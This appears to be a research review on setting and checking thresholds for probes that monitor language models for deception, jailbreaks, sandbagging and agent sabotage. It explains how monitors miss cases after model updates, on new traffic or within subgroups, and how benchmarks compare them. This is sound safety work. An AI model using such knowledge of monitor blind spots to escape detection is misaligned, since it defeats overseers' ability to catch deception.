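When the FPR is below target, the threshold is higher than it needs to be and the monitor misses cases it could have caught. Gao's threshold for a 10% target flagged only 2.0% of the harmless high-stakes test cases, well within even the 5% limit. It detected 64.6% of the high-stakes conversations, compared with 50.0% at the threshold for a 5% target. Gao could not have known this in advance, because 69 harmless cases were too few to show that the lower threshold would stay within the 5% limit. A company with live traffic can check whether a lower threshold stays within its limit. If Anthropic had been willing to refuse 0.1% of traffic, its exchange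 classifier could have refused about 2.6 times as many exchanges, and would probably have stopped more attacks.

Too many false alarms can also reduce detection if reviewers can handle only a limited number of alerts. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, audited software that detects intrusions from records of a computer's processes, files and network connections. They replayed one detector's alerts with a cap of ten. Earlier alerts had filled the queue when two alerts about a real attack arrived, so the system discarded both, but a higher cap recovered them.

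### New topics, users and formats

Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for jailbreak detectors on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, targeting a 5% false positive rate (FPR). On real users' prompts, a linear probe's FPR was 12.4% to 19.8% for ToxicChat and 15.2% to 25.6% for WildChat, depending on the monitored model.

The small calibration set explains only part of this. The researchers estimate that chance could raise the FPR to about 9%. When they calibrated another detector on equally small samples of ToxicChat, its FPR on ToxicChat was lower than with the Dolly threshold, so the type of prompt mattered too.

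The probe's training may also have contributed, because its harmless examples included 300 other prompts from Dolly, which probably led it to score Dolly prompts low in general. A threshold set on Dolly would then be too low for prompts from other sources. Keeping the calibration prompts out of the training data, as Tehabsim and colleagues did, does not prevent this if both sets come from the same collection. Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat, though still not exactly.

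Thresholds that usually transfer well can still fail badly in some domains. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) set a threshold for a 5% FPR in each of 20 domains and applied it in all the others. The median FPR in a new domain was 7%, which many developers would accept, but it was at least 26% in the worst 5% of domain pairs. The AUROC was at least 0.79 in all 380 pairs, so the probe still ranked cases fairly well even where its threshold was badly wrong.

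Intrusion detectors also raise false alarms on unfamiliar data. On one computer in Moon and colleagues' audit, most false alarms came from network connections that had not appeared in the training data. Many of these detectors assign each process or file its highest score from any time window, so a threshold fitted to a short period may be too low for a longer one. Both problems arise when a threshold set on chats is applied to agents' runs, which contain unfamiliar tool calls and error messages and are often longer.

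### Old probes on updated models

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept the prompts the same and replaced the model. They trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold at a 1% FPR, then applied the same probe and threshold to a later version of the model. They ran 18 such tests on 16 updates of open-weight models. The FPR at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one. Four of the tests show the range:

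| Update | FPR multiplied by | Detection before | Detection after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base model to chat model | 15 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2 | 42.0% | 57.0% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.2 | 73.2% | 74.1% | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| Mistral 7B chat model, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

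In the first row, the FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Detection also doubled, but only because the monitor flagged far more prompts of every kind. The change in the last row is more dangerous, because the monitor flagged fewer prompts and missed at least twice as many harmful ones. AUROC changed by less than 0.006 in every test, so it revealed neither problem.

AUROC misses such changes because they can leave the order of the scores almost intact. If harmless scores are normally distributed, an update that raises every score by one standard deviation increases the FPR from 1% to 9.2% without changing the order. Changes in spread also matter. Shire and Kim could account for the change in FPR to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cases using the new mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores, but in only 46 using the mean alone.

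Some updates seem riskier than others. The FPR at least doubled in eight of nine tests in the first group, where almost all the updates turned a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model. In the second group, where most updates started from a chat model, the FPR doubled in two of nine tests and fell by more than half in one. The second group is closer to how a company updates a live service. But Shire and Kim also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so they cannot attribute the difference to the type of update.

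Shire and Kim fine-tuned a Mistral model. At the worst-affected layer, the false positive rate was 1.6 times its target after 25 training steps on everyday instructions from Alpaca, and 21 times after 25 steps on safety data. They suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side of the probe that indicates harm. If so, an update meant to make a model safer could disrupt its monitor the most. However, they ran each kind of training only once.

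An update can also make a probe worse at ranking positive examples above negative ones. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze probes on two open-weight models and measured their AUROC after 12 kinds of update. Fine-tuning lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, while quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, did so in only 1% to 3%. Probes for personal information degraded most and probes for refusals least. For harm probes, the median AUROC fell by only 0.024 across all updates, but the median detection rate at a 1% FPR fell by 10 percentage points.

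New probes that Duan trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the information had usually survived the update. Shire and Kim saw smaller drops in AUROC after their fine-tuning and could not explain the difference. The two studies used different models, training data and tasks.

### Groups that an average hides

An overall FPR can meet its target while one group gets most of the false alarms. In Gao's agent test, a comparison monitor that read only visible information had an overall FPR of 2.67%, within its 5% target, but its FPR was 14.29% on tasks that used the workplace chat app Slack.

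This gap rests on two false alarms among 75 harmless cases. Both were in Slack, which had 14 of those cases, and the 95% confidence interval for Slack's false alarm rate runs from about 2% to 43%. If every case had been equally likely to cause a false alarm, both would have fallen in Slack about 3% of the time. The chance of both falling in the same group, whichever of the four it was, would have been higher. But all the monitor's correct detections were in Slack too, which suggests that it gave Slack tasks higher scores in general.

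A model update can also change the FPR much more for one group of prompts than on average. When Phi-3.5-mini replaced Phi-3-mini, the FPR on Shire and Kim's main test set rose by 17%, but the probe flagged 2.2 times as many prompts from XSTest, a set of safe requests that sound dangerous. A developer who checked only the average would probably have left the threshold unchanged.

Separate thresholds would give each group the same FPR, but they need far more data. A 1% target requires at least 299 independent harmless cases per group for 95% confidence, or 2,990 for ten groups. If the developer wants 95% confidence that all ten groups are within the target, each group needs 528 cases, because the groups share the 5% chance of error. Gao's 100 harmless calibration cases came from four groups of tasks, so at least one group had no more than 25, fewer than the 29 needed for even a 10% target.

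If each group has its own threshold, a group with many high-scoring harmless cases gets a higher one, so the monitor detects less misuse there. If security researchers have a higher threshold, attackers have a reason to pose as them. The developer could instead raise a single threshold until the worst-affected group meets the target false positive rate, but the monitor would then detect less misuse in every group. Separate thresholds make most sense for groups that users cannot easily choose, such as different products, and that are large enough to calibrate on.

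### Resetting the threshold

After a model update, the developer can run stored harmless prompts through the new model and set the threshold again. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 prompts in each of nine tests, and the average FPR returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Detection did not always return to its old level. For the first Mistral update, it was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% after the reset.

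Shire and Kim also compared ways of checking whether a reset is necessary. They counted a case as damaged if the FPR had at least doubled or fallen by half or more, and tried each check on 156 combinations of update and layer:

| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Large drop in AUROC, or AUROC below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |
| FPR estimated from the mean and spread of harmless scores | 91.8% | 89.8% |
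| Count of stored harmless prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| General test for any change in the harmless scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

Counting needs no new labels and uses the same scores as recalculating the threshold, so a developer who has already scored the prompts might as well recalculate it.

Duan proposes repairing the activations instead. The developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through both versions of the model, then fits a formula that converts the new activations into approximations of the old ones. This repaired the AUROC in all 111 cases that needed it. But when Shire and Kim tried two such formulas in their first group of tests, the FPR still missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine tests with one formula and in six with the other, so the developer still has to check the threshold after this repair.

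Stored prompts correct for a new model but not for new users, which requires recent traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues reset their thresholds on ToxicChat, which brought the FPR much closer to 5%. The linear probe's average detection rate over 12 kinds of jailbreak fell:

| Monitored model | Threshold from Dolly | Threshold from ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 | 88.0% | 68.3% |
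| Mistral | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 76.5% | 40.3% |

The probe had not become worse. The Dolly thresholds had detected more jailbreaks by flagging far more real users than the target allowed.

Recent traffic also contains unlabelled target cases, so choosing a threshold that keeps the overall flag rate constant can make the monitor less sensitive as deception becomes more common. Suppose the running example's probe detects 60% of deceptive answers at a 1% FPR, and 1% of answers are deceptive. It then flags 1.59% of all answers. If deception rises to 5% and the developer holds the flag rate at 1.59%, even a perfect probe could catch only 32% of the deceptive answers.

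Shire and Kim measured this effect with a similar shortcut. They reset thresholds on mixed traffic after an update, while the harmful share rose from 1% to 5%. In seven tests on one dataset, the FPR fell to 0.12–0.31 times its target and detection fell to 20.5–22.9%. When 25% of prompts were harmful, detection was at most 5%. A developer therefore has to remove target cases from recent traffic before calibrating on it, at least by reading the highest-scoring prompts.

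Changing the threshold cannot fix a probe that ranks harmful and harmless requests poorly. *The Entanglement Wall* took probes with an AUROC above 0.99 on ordinary test data and applied them to 70 pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless. At the old thresholds, the probes flagged 48 to 69 of the 70 harmless requests, depending on the probe. New thresholds chosen on labelled pairs still gave error rates of 23% to 33%.

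Resetting a threshold often on small samples makes the FPR fluctuate. A threshold set for a 1% FPR on 1,000 harmless answers can have a true FPR anywhere from about 0.55% to 1.8%, so a developer who draws a new sample every week could triple the FPR from one week to the next even when nothing else has changed. A developer can learn how long a threshold lasts by calibrating it on one month's traffic and testing it on later months, but not by randomly splitting one month's data. Moon and colleagues recommend the same chronological order for intrusion detectors.

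### Tracking a live monitor

The flag rate is the easiest number to track because it needs no labels. On a service with a million independent answers a day and a flag rate of 1%, chance moves the daily rate by only about 0.01 percentage points, so a rise to 1.05% would be noticeable within a day. The rise could come from more false alarms or from more deception. Reviewers can usually tell which by reading a sample of the alarms, if they can recognise the behaviour.

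A falling flag rate deserves as much attention as a rising one. It may be mistaken for an improvement, as it would have been after the second Mistral update.

The overall flag rate can stay steady even when something has changed, because a rise in one group can cancel a fall in another, so it helps to track each large group separately. It also helps to run the old and new versions of a system on the same cases and compare their decisions one by one. *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, which studied small rounding differences between runs of the same model, recommends this because overall accuracy understated the number of changed decisions by a factor of two to nine. The probe itself was stable, but rounding can change which word a model chooses as it writes, and the probe then scores a different text.

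Missed cases are much harder to track. Suppose 0.1% of answers are deceptive and reviewers read 3,000 random unflagged answers without finding a deceptive one. This would happen about 5% of the time even if the monitor caught nothing. If the monitor's detection rate fell from 60% to 30%, the number of deceptive answers per 10,000 unflagged ones would rise only from about four to seven.

Reviewers can find more misses by reading more of the unflagged answers that score just below the threshold, as long as they correct for this oversampling when they estimate the total number of misses. A developer can also keep a fixed set of labelled target cases and rescore them after every model update. This would have revealed the drop from 73.8% to 36.5% immediately. But it cannot reveal a new kind of deception missing from the set, so reviewers should still spend some of their time on a random sample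 of unflagged answers, including those with very low scores.

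## Why thresholds and detection rates are hard to compare across papers

Two papers can both report detection "at a 1% false positive rate" (FPR) but count false positives on different benign data and in different units, so ranking their probes by detection rate may put the worse one first.

Results can still be hard to compare when papers use the same set of lies. Kretschmar and colleagues published Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers, in November 2025. They label lies by a fixed protocol, first asking a model a question several times without any pressure to lie. If the answers agree, they treat them as the model's belief and count a later answer that contradicts it as a lie. They report balanced accuracy, which depends on a threshold. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested probes on four of the same datasets, but flagged every answer that scored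 above 0.5 and reported the detection rate.

### What nine studies chose

The table lists the main choices in nine studies from 2025 and 2026:

| Study | Target and model | Harmless data | Unit and score | Threshold | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Strategic deception; Llama 3.3 70B | Alpaca | Answer; mean over tokens | 1% FPR on Alpaca | AUROC, detection rate |
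| McKenzie and colleagues | High-stakes conversations; Llama 3.3 70B | Low-stakes conversations from the same datasets | Conversation; six aggregation rules | Point at 1% FPR on the ROC curve | AUROC, detection rate |
| *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* | Ten deception datasets; Gemma 2 9B | Honest answers from the same datasets | Answer; mean without the last five tokens | None | AUROC |
| Cooney and colleagues | Prompted and trained lies; 31 models, plus 13 trained to lie | Alpaca for the threshold, honest answers for the test | Answer; mean, or one yes/no token | 1% FPR on Alpaca | Balanced accuracy, AUROC, detection rate |
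| Moustafa and colleagues | Four kinds of lie from Liars' Bench; Mistral Small 3.1 24B | Honest answers from the same datasets | Answer; mean | Fixed at 0.5 | AUROC, detection rate |
| von Klinski and colleagues | False answers given in character; three models | True answers from the same models | Answer; each probe's original rule | None | AUROC |
| Kramár and colleagues | Cyberattack requests; Gemini 2.5 Flash | Ordinary prompts and hard negatives | Prompt; several rules | Lowest weighted error | Error rates |
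| Zhang and colleagues | Misreporting by agents; GLM-4.7-Flash | Neutral turns | Turn for false alarms, run for detection; maximum | 1%, 2% and 5% FPR | AUROC, detection rate |
| *Telling FIBS*, sabotage test | Sabotage by agents; Qwen3.5-397B | Honest steps | Step; difference between two follow-up answers | 1% FPR on the test steps | AUROC, detection rate |

Even the first and fourth rows are hard to compare, though they look most alike because both use Alpaca, average scores over an answer and aim for a 1% false alarm rate. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' released code sets the threshold on tokens instead of answers. Cooney and colleagues' 1% applies only to Alpaca, while their balanced accuracy includes the false alarm rate on the test's honest answers, which can be very different.

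The studies also differ in what they count as a target case. EleutherAI, a research group that competed in the July 2026 lie-detection contest Aletheia's Quest, criticises the Liars' Bench definition for leaving out the intention to mislead. In one example, a model says that Ankara is in Turkey, says that it will now give a deceptive answer, and then says that Ankara is in Luxembourg. Liars' Bench counts this as a lie, even though the model has just told the user the truth. Zhang and colleagues instead label misleading reports without claiming anything about the agent's intent.

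Removing borderline cases can also make a test easier. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the stakes of each conversation from 1 to 10, then discarded those rated 4 to 7 and those GPT-4o was unsure about. This makes the labels more reliable, but real traffic includes borderline conversations, so the probe would probably detect a smaller share of high-stakes conversations there at the same FPR.

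### One probe with five detection rates

The probe from the running example catches 80 of 100 deceptive answers at a threshold of 0.5, 60 at 0.7 and 35 at 0.9. Suppose it also catches 15 at 0.95, and four researchers each set a threshold for a 1% FPR:

- The first uses short instructions, such as requests to name a shop. Ten of 1,000 answers score above 0.5.
- The second uses everyday chats. Ten of 1,000 answers score above 0.7.
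- The third uses the same kind of chats but counts conversations of ten answers. At 0.9, the FPR is 0.1% per answer, or about 1% per conversation if false alarms are independent.
- The fourth uses honest answers from scenarios that tempt the model to lie. Ten of 1,000 score above 0.95.

The third researcher's detection rate also depends on how many of the ten answers are lies:

| Harmless data | Unit | Threshold | Detected at 1% FPR |
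|---|---|---|---|
| Short instructions | Answer | 0.5 | 80% |
| Everyday chats | Answer | 0.7 | 60% |
| Everyday chats | Conversation with one lie | 0.9 | 36% |
| Everyday chats | Conversation with three lies | 0.9 | 73% |
| Honest answers under temptation | Answer | 0.95 | 15% |

The probe can flag a conversation containing three lies by detecting any one of them. If it misses each lie independently with probability 0.65, it misses all three with probability 0.65³, or 27%.

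All five rates are correct, and the probe's weights are the same for each. Suppose another probe detects 70% of the deceptive answers when its threshold is set on short instructions. It looks better than the first probe, which detects 60% in the second row, but the first probe detects 80% when its threshold is also set on short instructions.

Detection rates varied widely with the random seed in Gao's test of agents that receive malicious instructions. Gao evaluated ten versions that differed only in the seed used for the agent's attempts, with one attempt per case and a new threshold for each version. At a 10% target, the detection rate of the monitor that read only visible information ranged from 4.8% to 94.4%, and a researcher who had run only one version could have published either number. Small samples explain some of this variation, since the first version had only 14 unsafe cases.

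### What can be compared

The detection rates of two probes are comparable if the probes monitor the same model and the researcher uses the same target cases, harmless data, unit and FPR for both. The raw thresholds can still differ, because each probe has its own scale. McKenzie and colleagues' comparison of six aggregation rules and FAR.AI's comparison of four types of probe both meet these conditions.

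Comparing probes on the same data still requires judgement. Von Klinski and colleagues ran earlier probes on the same answers, but kept each probe's original training data and its rule for choosing tokens. They therefore describe their study mainly as a comparison of training data. They chose each probe's layer by its AUROC on validation data, except for two of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes, for which this method would have selected layers 4 and 5. For these two, they used layers 22 and 36, which gave the probes an advantage because those layers had worked best on a separate role-playing test.

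Using the same threshold, such as 0.5, for every probe doesn't make their detection rates comparable. On multiple-choice questions in harmful contexts, two of Moustafa and colleagues' probes had almost the same AUROC, 0.64 and 0.62, but at a threshold of 0.5 the first detected 96% of the lies and the second detected none. The first probe must also have flagged at least about a third of the honest answers. An ROC curve that reaches a detection rate of 96% at an FPR of *f* has an area of at least 0.96 × (1 − *f*), so with an AUROC of 0.64, *f* must be at least about a third.

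### What AUROC and balanced accuracy repair

AUROC does not depend on the threshold or the scale of the scores, but it still depends on the model, the harmless data, the target cases and the unit of analysis. It also does not determine a probe's detection rate at a 1% FPR. Gao points out that calculating AUROC over single attempts gives more weight to cases with more attempts.

Results also depend on how researchers combine datasets. Von Klinski and colleagues calculate a separate AUROC for each of their 15 characters and average the results. Suppose that for one character, honest answers score 0 and lies score 1, while for another, honest answers score 2 and lies score 3. The AUROC is 1 for each character, so the average is 1. Pooling the answers gives an AUROC of 0.75, because lies outscore honest answers in only three of the four possible pairs. A monitor with one threshold can't catch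 both lies without also flagging an honest answer, so the pooled AUROC is more relevant for such a monitor.

Balanced accuracy corrects for different proportions of lies and honest answers, but not for a badly placed threshold. In Aletheia's Quest, one of the organisers' baseline probes had an AUROC of 0.854 on a Qwen model's answers and a balanced accuracy of 0.500, no better than chance. If the scores for lies and honest answers followed bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would have given a balanced accuracy of about 0.77. The organisers ranked entries by balanced accuracy for three weeks, then switched to AUROC.

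Comparisons of balanced accuracy can also mix different ways of setting thresholds. Cooney and colleagues compared their probes with a language model that read the monitored model's reasoning and rated, from 0 to 10, how confident it was that the model was lying. They set the probes' thresholds using Alpaca but chose the language model's threshold of 8 by judgement. Part of the gap in balanced accuracy could therefore come from how the thresholds were set.

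### Carrying a recipe to another model

A probe's weights only work with the model they were trained on, so researchers usually build a new probe for each model using the same training prompts, relative layer depth and aggregation rule. The results often change a great deal from one model to the next.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' recipe detected sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) in Llama 3.3 70B with an AUROC above 0.96. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* applied the default recipe to the much smaller Gemma 2 9B and got an AUROC of 0.518 for sandbagging, close to chance. The recipe's AUROC on Gemma averaged 0.689 over ten deception datasets, although it reached 0.984 on a game in which the model must convince the user of something false. Gemma also generated its own answers, so the test cases changed along with the model.

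Gemma's activations contained the information needed to detect deception. Probes that the researchers trained directly on each dataset had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. It was hard to find the right direction without labelled examples from the dataset, and a developer may not have such examples for a new kind of deception.

Other parts of a recipe transfer just as unpredictably:

- *Layer.* When Moustafa and colleagues moved a linear probe from 20% to 66% of the model's depth, its AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.84 on one kind of lie and fell from 0.64 to 0.31 on another.
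- *Follow-up question.* *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) tested the effect of asking the model whether it had responded truthfully before applying the probe. This left AUROC unchanged or raised it for Llama models, but lowered it for Qwen models.
- *Direction.* Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built one probe from a model's "yes" and "no" to the question of whether it was being deceptive, and reversed its direction because this worked better in their tests. In von Klinski and colleagues' tests, its AUROC was 0.196 with the original prompts and 0.655 when true and false answers had the same prompt. A developer who reversed the probe again after the first test would get 0.804 there, but 0.345 in the second.

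All five linear probes that EleutherAI tested after the contest ranked lies below honest answers on at least one unfamiliar dataset. A detection rate or AUROC from one model and dataset therefore doesn't reliably predict the result on another.

### Gao's eight-part specification

Gao proposes that every claim about a monitor should come with a specification of eight things. The last column shows Gao's own entries for the test of agents that receive malicious instructions:

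| Part | What the researcher states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What the monitor should detect | The agent carries out the malicious instruction |
| Observability | What a monitor without activations could see | Everything up to the tool output with the instruction |
| Identity | What must not appear in both training and test data | The user's task |
| Timing | When the monitor reads the model | Before the agent's next action |
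| Unit | What counts as one case | Up to ten attempts at the same task |
| Comparator | The rival monitor without activations | A text classifier with forecasts from a language model |
| Calibration | The data and rule that set the threshold | 100 separate harmless cases, with 95% confidence |
| Cost | Computing, review time and harm from interventions | Review and intervention costs not measured |

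Gao also distinguishes three levels of claim. For "representation accessibility", a probe only has to rank new cases well. For "restricted predictive value", it must also improve on a competent rival that sees the same information at the same time, by more than chance could explain. "Alarm-policy validity" additionally requires:

- a threshold fixed on independent data
- enough target cases in the test
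- an FPR within the limit
- a detection rate above a minimum set in advance.

Two of Gao's four settings reached the second level and two stayed at the first. None reached the third.

Von Klinski and colleagues noticed a weakness in their first test that the comparator would also have revealed. True and false answers had different system prompts, so a program that read only the prompt would have classified every answer correctly. A probe cannot improve on that, so even one earlier probe's AUROC of 0.94 would not reach the second level.

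The specification would also have shown two other problems. Zhang and colleagues measured false alarms by turn but detection by run, so they would have had to enter both under "unit". Moustafa and colleagues would have had no harmless data to enter under "calibration".

Gao's form would probably not have caught the discrepancy in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' work, because their written description was correct and only the code differed. Someone filling in the form from the paper would have entered "answer". Gao's other safeguard, recalculating all the reported rates from saved scores, could have caught the discrepancy if whoever recalculated them had followed the description instead of reusing the code. Neither safeguard checks whether the answers labelled as lies are really lies.

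Filling in the eight parts takes perhaps half a page, but reaching the third level can take thousands of runs. For the test above, Gao generated 3,450 agent runs to train the monitors and 1,190 more for the final test. These runs still produced fewer unsafe cases than required. Recording the activations slowed the model by less than 0.1%.

The third level can also reject good monitors, because the FPR measured in the test must not exceed the target. Suppose a monitor's true FPR is 4% and the target is 5%. With 75 independent harmless test cases, the monitor has a 35% chance of raising at least four false alarms and failing. A larger test would make this less likely. Gao does not present the minimum detection rate of 80% as right for every monitor.

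The first two levels are probably enough for most research papers, as long as readers do not mistake results at those levels for evidence about a monitor in actual use. A company that wants to rely on a monitor needs evidence at the third level.

### Face recognition and Aletheia's Quest

Face recognition algorithms are tested more uniformly. Developers submit them to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs them on images the developers cannot see. NIST finds the threshold at which each algorithm wrongly matches a fixed share of pairs of different people, such as one in a million. It then reports how often the algorithm fails to match two photos of the same person at that threshold. Each algorithm can have its own score scale, but NIST sets every threshold using the same pairs.

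A shared test is easier to build for face recognition than for deception probes. The natural test case is a pair of photos, and identity records show whether both are of the same person. Harmless cases are also plentiful, since photos of a million people yield about 500 billion pairs of different people, though these pairs are not independent. A test for probes would need agreement on what counts as deception, and a common model, because probes run on a model's activations.

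Probe researchers had not agreed on a shared protocol by late 2026. Zhang and colleagues and FAR.AI both published in October 2026, and each group chose its own model, harmless data and unit.

Aletheia's Quest came closer to NIST's system. Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric ran all the detectors on the same transcripts from three families of models. The detectors had no internet access and at most 30 minutes for each dataset of 400 transcripts. Teams submitted a score and a yes-or-no decision for every transcript. The final ranking was to be based on a hidden test set.

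The contest did not rank entries by detection at a fixed FPR, and its datasets were too small to measure detection at a strict one. If half of the 400 transcripts were honest, a 1% FPR would allow only two false alarms, and a 0.1% FPR would allow none. A NIST-style test for probes would therefore need many more honest transcripts, which are easier to collect than deceptive ones.

### Shared control data or local calibration

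Public control data let others check a result and compare a new probe with an old one. If everyone used the same 10,000 chats, the same unit of analysis and the same open-weight model, a 1% false positive rate would mean the same thing in every paper.

Researchers can tune a probe to a public control set, even without intending to. If the set has 1,000 harmless answers and the target false positive rate is 1%, adding only the ten highest-scoring answers to the training data would probably lower the threshold and so raise the reported detection rate.

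Repeated testing carries a similar risk. Teams in Aletheia's Quest could submit an entry to the public leaderboard every 30 minutes. EleutherAI's balanced accuracy in the text-based category rose from 0.71 in the first week to 0.87 by the end of the second, after 26 submissions. Some of this was surely real progress, but it was impossible to tell how much from the leaderboard alone. EleutherAI later found that entries with almost identical scores could perform very differently on unfamiliar kinds of deception, so it built its own set of 28 datasets to choose between them.

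A hidden control set that the organiser regularly replaces would reduce this problem, but it would not make the data resemble any particular company's traffic. Bank customers and novelists have different harmless conversations with an assistant, so a threshold that flags 1% of a shared set might flag 0.2% of one group's conversations and 5% of the other's. Companies can avoid this mismatch by calibrating on their own traffic, but outsiders usually cannot check that calibration.

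Research papers should therefore use a shared set for the main comparison, and companies should set their working thresholds on their own traffic. If researchers published the score of every case and labeled which answers belong to the same conversation, others could calculate detection at a different FPR or for a different unit, such as the whole conversation, without running the model again.

A company could also report how often its local threshold flags the shared set. Suppose its monitor flags 1% of the company's own harmless traffic but only 0.1% of the shared chats. To compare the monitor with a published probe on the same model, outsiders should use the probe's detection rate when it flags 0.1% of the shared chats, not 1%. Both detection rates would still have to be measured on the same deceptive answers.
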